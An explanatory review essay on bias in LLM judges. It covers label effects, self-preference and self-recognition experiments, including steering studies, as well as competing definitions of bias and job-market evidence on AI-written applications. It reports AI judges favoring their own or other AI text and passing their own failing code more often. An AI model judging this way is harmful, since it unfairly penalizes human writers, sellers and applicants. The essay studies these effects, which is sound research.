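The scores for plain file names show how far each judge's ratings departed from those predicted by the judge's overall severity and the writer's overall quality. GPT and Gemini favored their own companies' texts when no author was named, and both gave lower scores when the file name credited an AI. Gemini's preference for its own company's writing was about four times as large as its penalty for AI names. Claude scored its own company's writing lower than predicted and also penalized AI names, so the two effects don't always have opposite signs.

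The penalty of about 0.12 points on a 10-point scale isn't directly comparable to the 34-point shift in the Queneau experiment, because one measures scores and the other measures choices. A small bias can change which of two nearly equal texts a judge chooses while barely changing the score it gives either one. The current models may also be less sensitive to labels than the 2025 models in that experiment. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same judges.

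### Why judges can penalize the AI label and still prefer AI text

The 2025 version of Haverals and Martin's paper was titled *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, but the LLMs in its main experiment preferred the human label, and showed no preference for the human writer when they didn't know who wrote the text. Label studies like this one therefore don't necessarily contradict the shopping and résumé experiments, in which LLMs strongly preferred AI-written text.

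A label test measures how the stated author affects the judge's choice. Because the text stays the same, its effect cancels when researchers subtract one condition from the other, so the result doesn't depend on whether the judge favors AI wording. A blind test measures the effect of the text instead.

In the shopping experiment, LLMs that saw no author labels chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time, or 2.09 in log-odds. The neutral labels in the Queneau experiment had an effect of 0.47. If true author labels lowered the shopping preference by the same amount, the log-odds would fall to 1.62, and the LLMs would still choose the AI descriptions 83% of the time. A researcher who ran only the label test would report a bias against AI and miss this preference for AI text.

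The preference for AI wording and the penalty for an AI label probably also have different origins. The preference may come from familiarity or from training on human ratings. Haverals and Martin suggest that the label penalty arises because "AI-generated" often appears next to criticism in training data, and because training on human preferences teaches models to defer to people. Experiments on articles, paintings and music have repeatedly found that people rate a work lower when they think a machine made it, so an LLM trained on human writing could easily learn the same bias. This explanation is plausible but untested. Testing it would require changing the training data and measuring the label effect again.

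A label doesn't always strengthen a preference that already exists. In the medical study of eight LLMs, Ansari and colleagues repeated their ranking of medical answers on 200 questions, this time with the name of the model that wrote each answer. Judges had placed their own answers 1.24 places higher than the other judges did when blind, and they placed them 1.15 places higher when they could see the names. Revealing the names therefore slightly reduced self-preference, whereas the label "your own selection" raised scores in the experiment by Chae and colleagues. However, a model's name is a less direct statement than "your own", and the medical judges saw all eight names at once. All the names were also accurate, so the results can't show how judges would have ranked an answer that carried another model's name.

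Ansari and colleagues also cite evidence that LLMs can prefer AI text without any idea of who wrote it. Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) found that LLM judges favored AI-written clinical answers over human ones. The preference seemed to depend more on length and language than on whether the judge could tell the two apart. In one experiment, long answers still scored well when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

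Removing author names from the texts eliminates the label effect but leaves a preference for wording intact. Popov recommends scrambling a document's metadata before an LLM assesses it and averaging the scores of several models over several runs, which would also dampen document-specific effects. Adding a true "AI-generated" label is a poor way to correct a pro-AI preference. It might bring the average choice closer to 50%, but only if the label effect and the wording preference happened to be about equal, and it would lower the scores of AI texts that the judge had not overrated. The question of labels will come up more often because, as Popov notes, European Union law now requires AI systems to mark their output in machine-readable form.

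An LLM judge may also guess who wrote an unlabeled text, as human readers do. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, readers based their guesses on cues such as repetitive word choice, sentences of similar length, punctuation and the number of references. If an LLM judge makes similar guesses and penalizes texts it takes to be AI-written, its preference for unlabeled AI text understates how much it favors the wording.

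## Whether the judge recognizes its own writing

Without an author label, a judge can favor its own text for being its own only if something in the text reveals who wrote it. Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own writing from writing by people and other models. If self-recognition causes self-preference, a model that gets better at recognizing its own writing should also favor that writing more.

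### The summary experiments

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this prediction in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They took 1,000 news articles each from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, two collections that include a human-written summary of every article. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B also summarized the articles. Each model then compared one of its summaries with one by a person or another model, answering separate prompts about which it had written and which was better. Every pair appeared in both orders, and the model's score was the average probability it gave its own summary.

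GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. All three models were best at telling their summaries from human ones. Llama 2 could not tell its own from those of either GPT model, and GPT-3.5 had trouble telling its own from GPT-4's. The models also preferred their own summaries, most strongly over human ones. For any two models, the two self-preference scores added up to more than 100%, so on some articles both models must have favored their own summary, and at least one must have been wrong. However, swapping the order of the summaries reversed 25% of GPT-4's answers, 58% of GPT-3.5's and 89% of Llama 2's.

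The researchers then changed how well the models recognized their own summaries. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries labeled with the correct author. After 500 examples, both models were more than 90% accurate on summaries of other articles. The researchers trained other copies on control tasks: picking the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, always answering "1", or answering at random. Across all versions, the better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Training on one news collection had a similar effect when the models were tested on the other.

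Panickssery and colleagues call this initial evidence that LLMs prefer their own text because they recognize it, but say the correlation doesn't prove it. They tested one alternative explanation, that fine-tuning had improved the models' summaries. When models compared summaries from the fine-tuned and original versions, they gave the new ones an average preference of only 46%.

### What else could produce the correlation

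Self-recognition and self-preference could show the same linear correlation even if the judges can't recognize their own writing. Suppose each model, when asked which summary it wrote, names the one it likes better. A model that prefers its own summary 70% of the time then scores 70% on both measures, and one that prefers its own 55% of the time scores 55% on both. The measures are perfectly correlated because each model's preference determines its answer to the recognition question.

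When asked which of two texts they wrote, models seem to choose partly by which text is better. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. When models compared two texts, their recognition scores closely followed their preference scores, with one accounting for 61% to 89% of the variation in the other, depending on the type of text. Models were almost always right when the other author was much weaker, as measured by human votes on Chatbot Arena, and did worse than chance when it was stronger. We would expect this if models claim whichever text is better, since a model that knew its own style would not do worse than chance against a stronger author.

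Quality doesn't fully account for the models' accuracy. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how accurate each model would be against an equally strong author. The estimate was above 50% for 21 of 23 model configurations, and for 17 of those the whole 95% interval was too.

The fine-tuning results are also harder to explain by quality, because the models were trained to identify the true author, not the better text. But the training and the preference test both showed two summaries and asked for a "1" or a "2". A model that has learned to give the number of the summary in its own style may keep doing so when asked about quality. Its self-preference would then rise even if it had no belief about who wrote either summary.

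The control tasks don't rule out sensitivity to surface features as an explanation. The models trained on them fell on the same line as the others, although counting vowels teaches a model nothing about authorship. If their recognition and preference moved together, that sensitivity could explain both. Panickssery and colleagues reply that a feature such as length may be how a model recognizes itself, which would make it part of their explanation rather than a rival to it. That is a reasonable account of recognition, but a judge that likes long summaries will favor any long summary, including those written by other models.

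It is also unclear how much the original models preferred their own summaries. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the comparison on both news collections with control summaries by other models, neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 favored its own summaries more than the controls, though the controls came from newer models that may have written better summaries. The test did not include the fine-tuned models, whose preferences could still have changed with training.

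Two later studies found the same link without fine-tuning. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open judges whether they had written each output. On programming problems, when judges recognized their own failed solutions as theirs, they passed them 1.88 times as often as unrelated models' failures, compared with 0.72 times as often when they didn't. The gap was smaller on medical conversations (1.01 and 0.78) and within the margin of error on simple instructions (1.16 and 1.09). Recognition may have made the judges lenient, or a judge that mistakes a faulty program for a correct one may be more likely both to claim it and to pass it.

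Mahbub and Feng found a correlation of 0.63 between self-recognition and self-preference in about 6,700 comparisons where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. The texts explained answers to multiple-choice questions, so a judge could claim an explanation as its own and prefer it because it agreed with the judge's answer, without noticing the style.

### How well current models recognize themselves

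*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, mostly failed to recognize their own writing. Each model read one text at a time and said whether it had written it. Only a tenth of the texts were its own, so a model that always said no would have been 90% accurate. The models averaged 82% on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500. When they had to choose the author from a list of all ten models, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing.

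The models' guesses were far from random, though. They attributed 97.7% of the longer texts to GPT or Claude models, which had written 40%, and only four of the ten models ever named themselves. In their reasoning, the models often associated good writing with these two families. In one case, GPT-5 ruled out GPT-5 as the author because it believed GPT-5 had not been released. Asking a model to name the author therefore also tests its knowledge of AI companies and their products, which a judge doesn't need in order to favor a familiar style.

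St. Amand and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between studies to the form of the test. Models recognized their own writing more accurately when they compared two texts than when they judged one alone, and when the texts appeared in the user's message than when the researchers presented them as the model's own earlier replies. Many preference experiments show a judge two texts in one message, which is the format in which recognition is easiest.

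A model may also respond differently to its own text without being able to identify it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain five chat models were about the next word as they read replies to the same questions. Each was less uncertain when reading its own reply than when reading any other model's. The gap was absent in a base model, which has not yet been trained to be a chatbot, and near zero in the smallest chat models. Chat models could also report when someone else had written part of their reply, but this ability relied on a different internal mechanism. A judge that does poorly on explicit recognition tests may therefore still be influenced by familiarity. But familiarity alone doesn't explain the leniency that Pombal and colleagues measured. Even among the quarter of programs that the judges found most predictable, they passed their own failing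 programs 1.48 times as often as others'.

### Changing recognition by training or steering

St. Amand and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning experiment with newer models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. Training them to recognize their own replies in conversations raised their preference for their own text by a median of 25 percentage points in pairwise comparisons, and by 7 points when they judged one text at a time. Recognition training could also raise a model's preference for its own answers on AlpacaEval, where each model ranked all the models' answers to 805 instructions, including its own. A habit of answering "1" or "2" is a less likely explanation there, because the judge has to rank many answers, but the model may still have learned to prefer its own style.

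Researchers can also change a model's judgment of authorship without changing the text or retraining the model. As a model reads, each layer represents every word or word-piece as a long list of numbers, called activations. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, took 290 pairs of texts for which Llama 3 8B had correctly said that it wrote its own text and not the human one. (Nina Panickssery is a different researcher from Arjun Panickssery, who led the summary experiments.) They subtracted the average activations for the human texts from the average for the model's own texts. The resulting list of numbers is called a direction, and adding it to the activations while the model answers is called steering.

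Steering along this direction made the model claim it had written a text, regardless of the real author, and steering the opposite way made it deny authorship. Removing the direction cut its claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%. Applying the direction only to the words of one text as the model read them could change which of two texts it picked as its own.

This method could test the causal claim more cleanly than fine-tuning. A researcher could apply the direction to one of two texts and ask the model which is better instead of who wrote it. If the model's preference shifted toward the text it now took for its own, belief about authorship would have caused the shift, because the words would be the same. Chae and colleagues got a similar effect by telling judges that a selection was their own, so the idea is plausible. But Ackerman and Panickssery measured only claims of authorship.

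In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) steered the judge's preference directly. Llama 3.1 8B compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and a panel of three other models decided which was better. The researchers built a steering direction from the difference between the judge's biased and unbiased verdicts. When the judge wasn't told who wrote each summary, steering reversed 97% of the verdicts in which it had chosen its own summary but the panel preferred GPT-3.5's. Steering also reversed 87% of the verdicts in which both had preferred the judge's summary, but only 23% of those in which both had preferred GPT-3.5's. So it mostly turned the judge away from its own summaries, whether or not the panel thought they were better. This shows that the judge's preference for its own summaries is at least partly separable inside the model, but not that recognition causes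 the preference.

### What the models recognize

Much of the apparent self-recognition in these tests may be recognition of a type of writing. When Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all the texts to the same length, Llama 3 8B lost most or all of its ability to tell its own texts from those of other chat models, but it could still tell them from human texts. The texts that best matched its "self" direction were cheerful and conversational, while those that matched it least were unpleasant or technical.

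Asvin G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama 3.1 70B write one-sentence news summaries as different characters, then asked the model, in its normal role, whether it had written them. The probability that it answered yes was 85% to 88% for its ordinary summaries and near zero for human ones. The probability was 89% for summaries it had written as a librarian but only 5% for those it had written as a pirate, so its answers depended on how closely a text resembled its usual assistant voice. The probability was also high for summaries written by its base model.

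*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) found, in a test on 8,192 news articles, that a simple classifier could use a model's activations to tell that model's short summaries from human ones. A judge could use the same information, even if it can't report it. But the test compared the model's summaries only with human ones, so the classifier may be detecting machine writing in general rather than that model's writing in particular.

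If a judge recognizes its own writing, that can explain, at most, why it favors its own text, not why it favors text by other models. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, judges overrated answers from their own model family about as much as their own answers. In the blind condition, the judges did not know which model had written an answer, so the researchers describe their self-preference as an affinity for a model's own output, not as recognition. In the shopping experiment, all five judges strongly preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to human ones, though four of the judges were other models. Across products, paper abstracts and film summaries, Żatuchin found that a model liked its own text more than the other judges did in only 4 of 15 cases, where chance would give 3.

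A judge could still favor fluent AI prose because it mistakes all of it for its own. GPT-4.1 named itself as the author of every text in the experiments by Bai and colleagues. After judges have chosen, asking them who wrote each text would show whether they prefer AI texts mainly when they identify them as their own. But a preference for AI text can arise without this mistake, as it did in the search retrievers, which don't write text.

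## When a preference counts as bias

Researchers define bias in LLM judges in different ways. Some call a judge biased if it picks AI texts more often than human ones, others if its choices differ from those of human readers or from the correct answers. Roytburg and colleagues call it biased if it favors its own text over an equally bad one by another model. Label studies test whether the verdict changes when only the stated author changes. The same judge can look heavily biased toward AI by one of these standards, nearly neutral by another, and biased against AI in a label test.

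### One invented judge, five results

In an invented example, people write one text on each of 100 topics, an LLM does the same, and that LLM judges the 100 pairs. Blind human readers prefer the AI text in 60 pairs and the human text in 40. The LLM picks the AI text in 54 of those 60 pairs and in 26 of the other 40, for a total of 80.

In the 40 pairs where readers preferred the human text, the researchers then replace the judge's text with an equally weak one by another model. The judge picks the replacement 24 times. They also repeat all 100 comparisons with author labels, and the judge picks the AI text 72 times when the labels are true and 86 times when they are swapped. A label effect as large as the one Haverals and Martin measured with neutral labels would produce these counts.

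| Standard | What the researchers compare | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | AI texts picked (80) and human texts picked (20) | 60 points toward AI |
| Human judgment | The judge's rate for AI text (80%) and the readers' rate (60%) | 20 points toward AI |
| Correct verdicts | Accuracy where the AI text is better (90%) and where the human text is better (35%) | 55 points toward AI |
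| Another author's text | The judge's rate for its own weaker texts (65%) and for another model's (60%) | 5 points toward itself |
| Stated author | The rate for AI text with true labels (72%) and with swapped labels (86%) | 14 points against AI |

One fairly simple judge would produce all of these results, even though they look contradictory. Suppose it adds 1.20 to the log-odds of picking any AI text, and another 0.21 if it wrote the text itself. It also adds 0.79 for the better text in each pair and subtracts 0.47 for a text labeled "AI". Without labels, the log-odds of picking its own text over a human one are 0.79 + 1.20 + 0.21 = 2.20, or a 90% chance, when its own text is better. When the human text is better, they are −0.79 + 1.20 + 0.21 = 0.62, or 65%. If the AI text comes from another model instead, only the 0.21 is removed, and the 65% falls to 60%.

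Each standard measures a different part of this sum. The parity gap includes every part, including quality. Subtracting the readers' rate removes some of the effect of quality. Comparing the judge's text with another model's cancels the 1.20, because both texts receive it, and comparing true with swapped labels leaves only the label effect. Researchers who report biases of 5 and 55 points can both be right about this judge, as long as neither uses their figure to answer the other's question.

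### The case for each standard

Selection rates have the advantage of not depending on anyone's opinion of which text is better. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* reports them as statistical parity. Hiring auditors often use a related measure, the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by another's. For the invented judge, it is 20/80, or 0.25. Such measures make most sense when the difference between the texts should not affect the choice. In that paper, for instance, both résumé summaries in a pair described the same applicant, so the applicant's merits can't explain why a judge picked one.

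When the texts matter, equal selection rates can be unfair. A judge that agreed with the readers on every invented pair would still have a parity gap of 20 points, and it could close the gap only by picking the text readers liked less in ten pairs. Selection rates can also be too noisy for strong conclusions. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models* describes an audit in which the adverse impact ratio revealed some disparities but had this problem. The researchers turned to experiments that altered résumés and interview transcripts, much as economists do when they test human employers.

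Laurito and colleagues use human judgment as their standard, and a published exchange about their paper shows why that choice matters. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, points out that developers train LLMs to imitate effective communication, so a preference for LLM prose may reflect "efficiency or alignment rather than prejudice". Yu also suspects that some of the human texts were less polished, particularly those by amateurs. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answer that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that scientists work hard on their abstracts. On efficiency, they ask what "effective" could mean if not effective for human readers. If it means that LLMs communicate better with other LLMs than people do, that is the risk they set out to investigate.

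The point about effectiveness seems right for texts that people will read. It is weaker when the text is only a means to another end, such as finding a paper with a particular result, because then a judge can be right even if readers disagree. The point about professional writers shows that the human texts weren't careless, but not that they were as good as the AI ones.

Questions with known answers avoid arguments about taste, which is why Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, and Mahbub and Feng, used them. The direction of a judge's errors matters more than their number, since a judge that errs equally often both ways is inaccurate but not biased. If the readers' verdicts count as correct, the invented judge makes 32 mistakes, and 26 of them favor AI. But few of the decisions people worry about have known answers. When researchers use human verdicts or a panel instead, as the résumé study did with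 its annotators, they are again comparing the model's choices with somebody's judgment.

Roytburg and colleagues count only a judge's extra preference for its own inferior text over an equally inferior one by another model, so that ordinary mistakes on hard questions aren't mistaken for narcissism. The result depends on who wrote the comparison text. In the invented data, the excess is two verdicts out of 40, which is indistinguishable from zero. If a person had written the comparison text and the judge had picked it 14 times out of 40, the excess would be 12 verdicts, or 30 percentage points.

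A reaction to authorship itself is closest to what most people mean by discrimination, which is treating someone differently because of who they are. A label test isolates this reaction better than any other design because only the author label changes. But LLM judges often see no author label. The invented judge would look biased against AI in a label test, yet in ordinary use it would pick the AI text in 26 of the 40 pairs where readers preferred the human one. A label can also be relevant information, for example in a contest that forbids AI.

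### Judging a text or the thing it describes

All the standards above depend on one text being better than the other. In many of the experiments, though, the judge chooses between the items that the texts describe. Laurito and colleagues stress that they told the LLMs to choose between products or papers, using the texts as descriptions. A judge that consistently picks the items with AI-written descriptions is treating AI prose as evidence that those items are better. Laurito and colleagues presume that this is bad reasoning unless someone shows otherwise.

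In an essay contest, the prose is part of what the judge assesses. If AI essays are clearer and better organized, a judge that picks them more often is doing its job. With a product, the prose is weak evidence of quality at best. A careful seller may write careful advertisements, but a GPT-4 description doesn't make a blender work better. Both descriptions in each pair also referred to the same item, so neither choice could get the imagined client a better product. A wrong choice harmed only the seller whose description the judge passed over.

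Papers fall between essays and products because they are judged partly on their writing. Laurito and colleagues suggest that an abstract's prose can be a fair guide to how the paper reads, but this holds only if the same author wrote both. If an LLM writes the abstract for a scientist's paper, a smooth abstract no longer shows how the paper reads.

The film experiment is the clearest case, because the volunteers who write Wikipedia's plot summaries have no part in making the films. How well a summary reads is therefore no evidence of whether the film is good. The LLMs still chose the film with GPT-4's summary 70% of the time, and people did so 58% of the time. Some of this preference could come from plot details that only one summary included. The rest would be an error that people also make to a lesser degree, and comparing the models with human readers subtracts the part they share.

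Researchers could separate the two kinds of judgment by asking the same judge which of two product descriptions is better written and which product to buy. A judge that distinguished between the questions could strongly prefer the AI text on the first and show hardly any preference for it on the second. GPT-3.5's preference for AI wording nearly disappeared when Yen-Shan Chen and colleagues changed the question in a similar way.

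### Taste-based and statistical discrimination

Economists distinguish two reasons why an employer might pass over members of a group. In taste-based discrimination, the employer dislikes dealing with the group and will hire worse workers to avoid doing so. In statistical discrimination, the employer has no such dislike but uses group membership as a clue to something hard to observe, such as productivity. Even if the clue is accurate on average, using it can be unfair to the individuals the employer misjudges.

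Laurito and colleagues describe the possible faults of LLM judges in similar terms. A judge may have a brute preference based on the author's identity and unrelated to its task, or it may draw a bad inference from signs of that identity. They count both as discrimination, which they define narrowly as a consequential pattern of choices that follows the candidates' identity and no other feature relevant to the choice. Under this definition, a judge that favored AI-written advertisements because AI users really sold better products would not be discriminating, though many economists would call that statistical discrimination.

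A preference for AI text fits neither category neatly, because the judge may like the prose and not the author. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov explains how this could happen without any hostility to other authors. LLMs differ in what they value in a text, and an LLM that revises a document moves it toward its own standard, so it finds little to object to when it later assesses the result. Kulveit and colleagues accept that their results may come from a reaction to AI style and a halo effect, in which a pleasing style improves the judge's opinion of whatever the text describes. They find it useful to think about the design and its implications in terms of identity, and say that a halo effect would be just as much of a reasoning error and do the same harm.

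More information can help tell taste from inference. An employer who uses group membership as a clue should stop once they see a candidate's test results, but one who dislikes the group will not. For an LLM shopper, a similar test would add independent reviews, technical test scores and a return rate to each description. If the preference for AI-written descriptions vanished, the model was probably using the prose to guess at missing information, but if it persisted, the prose was affecting the choice by itself.

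The difference affects how long a bias would last. The economist Gary Becker showed that under perfect competition the effect of prejudiced employers fades over time. Laurito and colleagues note that later models, which allow for market frictions or limited rationality, leave room for bias to persist. Becker's argument seems hard to apply to LLM judges, since it relies on some competitors lacking the prejudice, and all five judges in the shopping experiment strongly preferred GPT-4's descriptions. A bias can also become accurate over time. If shopping assistants favor AI-written advertisements for long enough, the surviving sellers will be those who use AI, and AI prose will then be good evidence of an established business.

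#### Can an experiment isolate authorship?

Laurito and colleagues call the definition of discrimination "a complex and contested matter" and cite the philosopher Lily Hu. In *What is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, Hu (2024) asks when a decision based on a factor correlated with race is a decision based on race. The usual approach is to identify the causal effects of race and decide which of them count. In a 2022 talk with the same title, Hu argued that such approaches "fail to get off the ground" and proposed starting with a constructivist theory of race, which holds that race is a product of social arrangements, not a natural trait.

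*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes a problem with the usual approach to showing discrimination. To show that race caused worse treatment, one has to ask how the person would have been treated if only their race had been different, but it is hard to say what that change would be. When researchers change the name on a job application, they change what an employer might guess about class, neighborhood and schooling as well as race.

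The same difficulty affects experiments that compare human and AI prose. Machine style consists largely of features such as long words, regular structure and few spelling mistakes, some of which also make a text better. An experiment can't change the style while keeping all of these features the same. So where clarity is part of what makes a text sound like a machine, there may be no answer to whether a judge prefers the text because it is clear or because it sounds like a machine. The style controls in the résumé study have the same problem.

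Authorship is easier to study than race because who wrote a text is an ordinary historical fact, and an experimenter can change the stated author without changing the text. Labels also carry associations, but neutral labels reduce that problem, so Hu's objection applies more strongly to experiments that vary the prose than to those that vary the label.

### When writing is evidence of ability

Prose can also be a fair clue to the person who wrote it, which is partly why employers read cover letters. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a demanding act can signal ability if it is easier for able people, because they will do it more. A letter that takes thought and time to write could be such a signal, and an LLM judge that favored well-written applications would then be making a sensible inference.

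Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires*, contrast this signaling view with what they call the clarity view. On the clarity view, good writing makes the facts in a résumé easier to find, so the employer judges the applicant more accurately, even though the writing itself doesn't reveal ability.

An experiment tested the two views on a large online job market in June and July 2021. Half of the 480,948 new jobseekers got a writing tool that underlined mistakes in their profiles and suggested corrections. Unlike ChatGPT, the tool did not generate text or take instructions. The profiles in this group had fewer errors, and the weakest writers improved most. Employers hired these jobseekers 8% more often in their first month and paid them 10% more per hour, although they hadn't sent more applications or asked for higher wages.

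If writing had been a signal of ability, the tool would have helped weaker workers pass for stronger ones, and employers should have been disappointed. But Wiles and colleagues found that employers privately rated the assisted workers as highly as the others, hired them for at least as many hours, and were just as likely to hire them again. The result supports the clarity view, though Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that writing quality may instead be a poor indicator of ability, and that employers may have been wrong to care about it.

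Neither reading fits the résumé preferences of LLM judges very well. Clearer writing should help strong applicants and expose weak ones. When Xu, Li and Jiang had GPT-4o improve only the wording of human summaries, it then picked its own version about 90% of the time. If it chose its own versions only because they made the facts easier to read, we would expect it to prefer the vaguer human version for a fair number of weak candidates, unless it assumes the worst about anything a summary leaves unclear. One could test whether clarity explains the preference by asking the judge factual questions about the applicant from each version. If it answered equally well from both, clarity could not be the explanation.

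#### What LLMs did to the signal

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, reach a different conclusion about the value of writing. They studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. An LLM scored each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely the worker had tailored it to the job. The researchers used click data to measure how long each worker spent on the application.

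Before LLMs came into wide use, tailoring worked much as Spence described. Proposals that workers spent longer on scored higher, even among proposals by the same worker. To employers, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher was worth as much as a bid about $26 lower, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Among hired workers, each extra point on the scale was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating.

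After LLMs spread, the average score rose from 5.2 to 7.5, but the scores no longer predicted five-star jobs. The value employers placed on a better proposal fell to about $15. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower. An LLM did the scoring, so part of the rise in the average could come from a preference for AI prose. Such a preference couldn't directly explain why employers valued better proposals less, because that finding depends on whom they hired, but distorted scores would still make the estimate less accurate.

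Galdin and Silbert then simulated the older market without written signals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, partly because able workers tended to have higher costs and could not compete on price alone. The simulation assumes that nothing else changes, but real employers may find other ways to test applicants.

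Galdin and Silbert say that the findings of Wiles and colleagues directly contradict the signaling account, but the two studies measured different kinds of writing. The tool in the earlier experiment cleaned up a profile that the worker reused for every application. Galdin and Silbert scored general qualities such as good writing separately and found that, before LLMs, employers put no detectable value on them. Employers valued evidence that the worker had read the particular job post. So spelling and polish may never have been strong signs of ability, while effort on a specific application was one until LLMs could write tailored applications.

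Other evidence from job markets supports this. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also used Freelancer.com and found that access to the site's AI tool led to better-tailored letters and more callbacks. Letters by people who had written poorly before improved most. In two field experiments, *Labor market signals* (2026) found that LLMs improved cover letters, mostly those of weaker applicants, but did not bring more interviews, because the gains came in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using LLMs valued good letters that people had written themselves more highly.

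Those recruiters were reacting to authorship, which was sensible because an "AI" label on a polished letter is a reason to think the polish took little effort. A label penalty in hiring is therefore not automatically a bias. A label penalty is a bias when the label is irrelevant to the question, such as whether a story contains the letter "e".

The job-market results also mean that a preference can become a bias even if the judge doesn't change. An LLM that learned from older text to associate a well-tailored letter with a capable applicant would have been right in 2021. A few years later, the same association would lead it to reward applicants for using the tool. Xu, Li and Jiang used human résumés from before that change, and the AI versions reflected no effort by the applicant. A judge that took those versions as signs of a stronger candidate was drawing a conclusion the text no longer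 supported.

Galdin and Silbert's method of pricing a signal would improve the shopping experiment too. When a judge must choose between identical products, even a slight preference can decide every choice. The 89% rate for GPT-4's descriptions therefore shows a consistent preference but not necessarily a strong one. Researchers could vary the prices and find the discount at which the judge picks the human-described product half the time. A discount of a few cents would mean that AI prose acts as a tiebreaker, while a 20% discount would mean that the judge was wasting its client's money.

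### A judge that reads better than people

In all the comparisons with human readers, the model may simply be the better judge. If the AI text in the invented data were really better in 80 of the 100 pairs, and readers spotted the better text only two-thirds of the time, they would prefer the AI text in 60 pairs. A perfect judge would pick the AI text in about 53 of those 60 pairs and about 27 of the other 40. The invented judge, which is heavily biased, picked it in 54 and 26. The two judges are therefore almost impossible to tell apart on unlabeled comparisons that include the judge's own text.

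To test whether the judge or the original readers were right, the researchers could give the 26 disputed pairs, in which the judge picked the AI text and the readers picked the human one, to a new group of readers. If the judge was right, new readers as skilled as the first group would prefer the AI text in about 17 of the 26. If the original readers were reliable, the new ones would mostly prefer the human text again. The method fails if both groups share a mistaken taste, so some pairs should have a fact or a later outcome that shows which text is better.

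The same arithmetic applies to the real figures. People chose GPT-4's abstracts 61% of the time and the LLMs did so 78% of the time. If the LLMs were always right, people would have picked the better abstract 70% of the time, which is believable for research assistants reading outside their field. For product descriptions, the rates were 36% and 89%, so on the same assumption people would have picked the better description only 32% of the time. That is worse than chance, so carelessness could not explain it, and something in the sellers' prose would have to have systematically misled them. The reply is therefore reasonable for abstracts but strained for products.

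### Who bears the cost of the errors

Even a proven bias may not be worth removing. Popov treats this as an economic question whose answer depends on how much each kind of wrong decision harms the decision-makers and the applicants. The question is now a practical one in economics, where leading journals began in 2026 to use an LLM-based tool, Refine.ink, to check the technical quality of submissions before publication.

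The two groups can have very different interests. If the readers were right, the invented judge makes 32 mistakes, 26 against human writers and 6 against AI texts. If the researchers removed its advantage for AI texts and its smaller advantage for its own texts, and changed nothing else, it would pick the better text 69% of the time, whether a human or an AI wrote that text. It would then make 31 mistakes, about 12 against human texts and 19 against AI texts. An employer who wants the best text and doesn't care who wrote it would gain almost nothing from the correction, but human writers would face about half as many wrongful rejections.

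The two kinds of error also differ in how easily they can be fixed. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* notes that a first screening that rejects a qualified applicant removes that person for good, whereas one that lets a weak applicant through wastes some interview time. An employer notices the wasted interviews but may never learn about the rejected applicants. A firm that judged its screening tool by interviewers' complaints would therefore miss the qualified people who wrote their own applications and were rejected because of the tool's preference for AI text.

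The right remedy also depends on whether the preference is a bias. Yu asks whether to correct the judges or give more people access to LLMs. Wider access makes sense if AI text is better and the judges are right to prefer it. If the judges are biased, wider access would mean asking people to pay for protection against that bias. Laurito and colleagues call this a "gate tax" and regard it as a direct financial injustice to those who pay. They add that people who can't afford the best LLMs would lose out even if the judges' preference were entirely justified, so a finding of no bias would not show that the outcome was fair.
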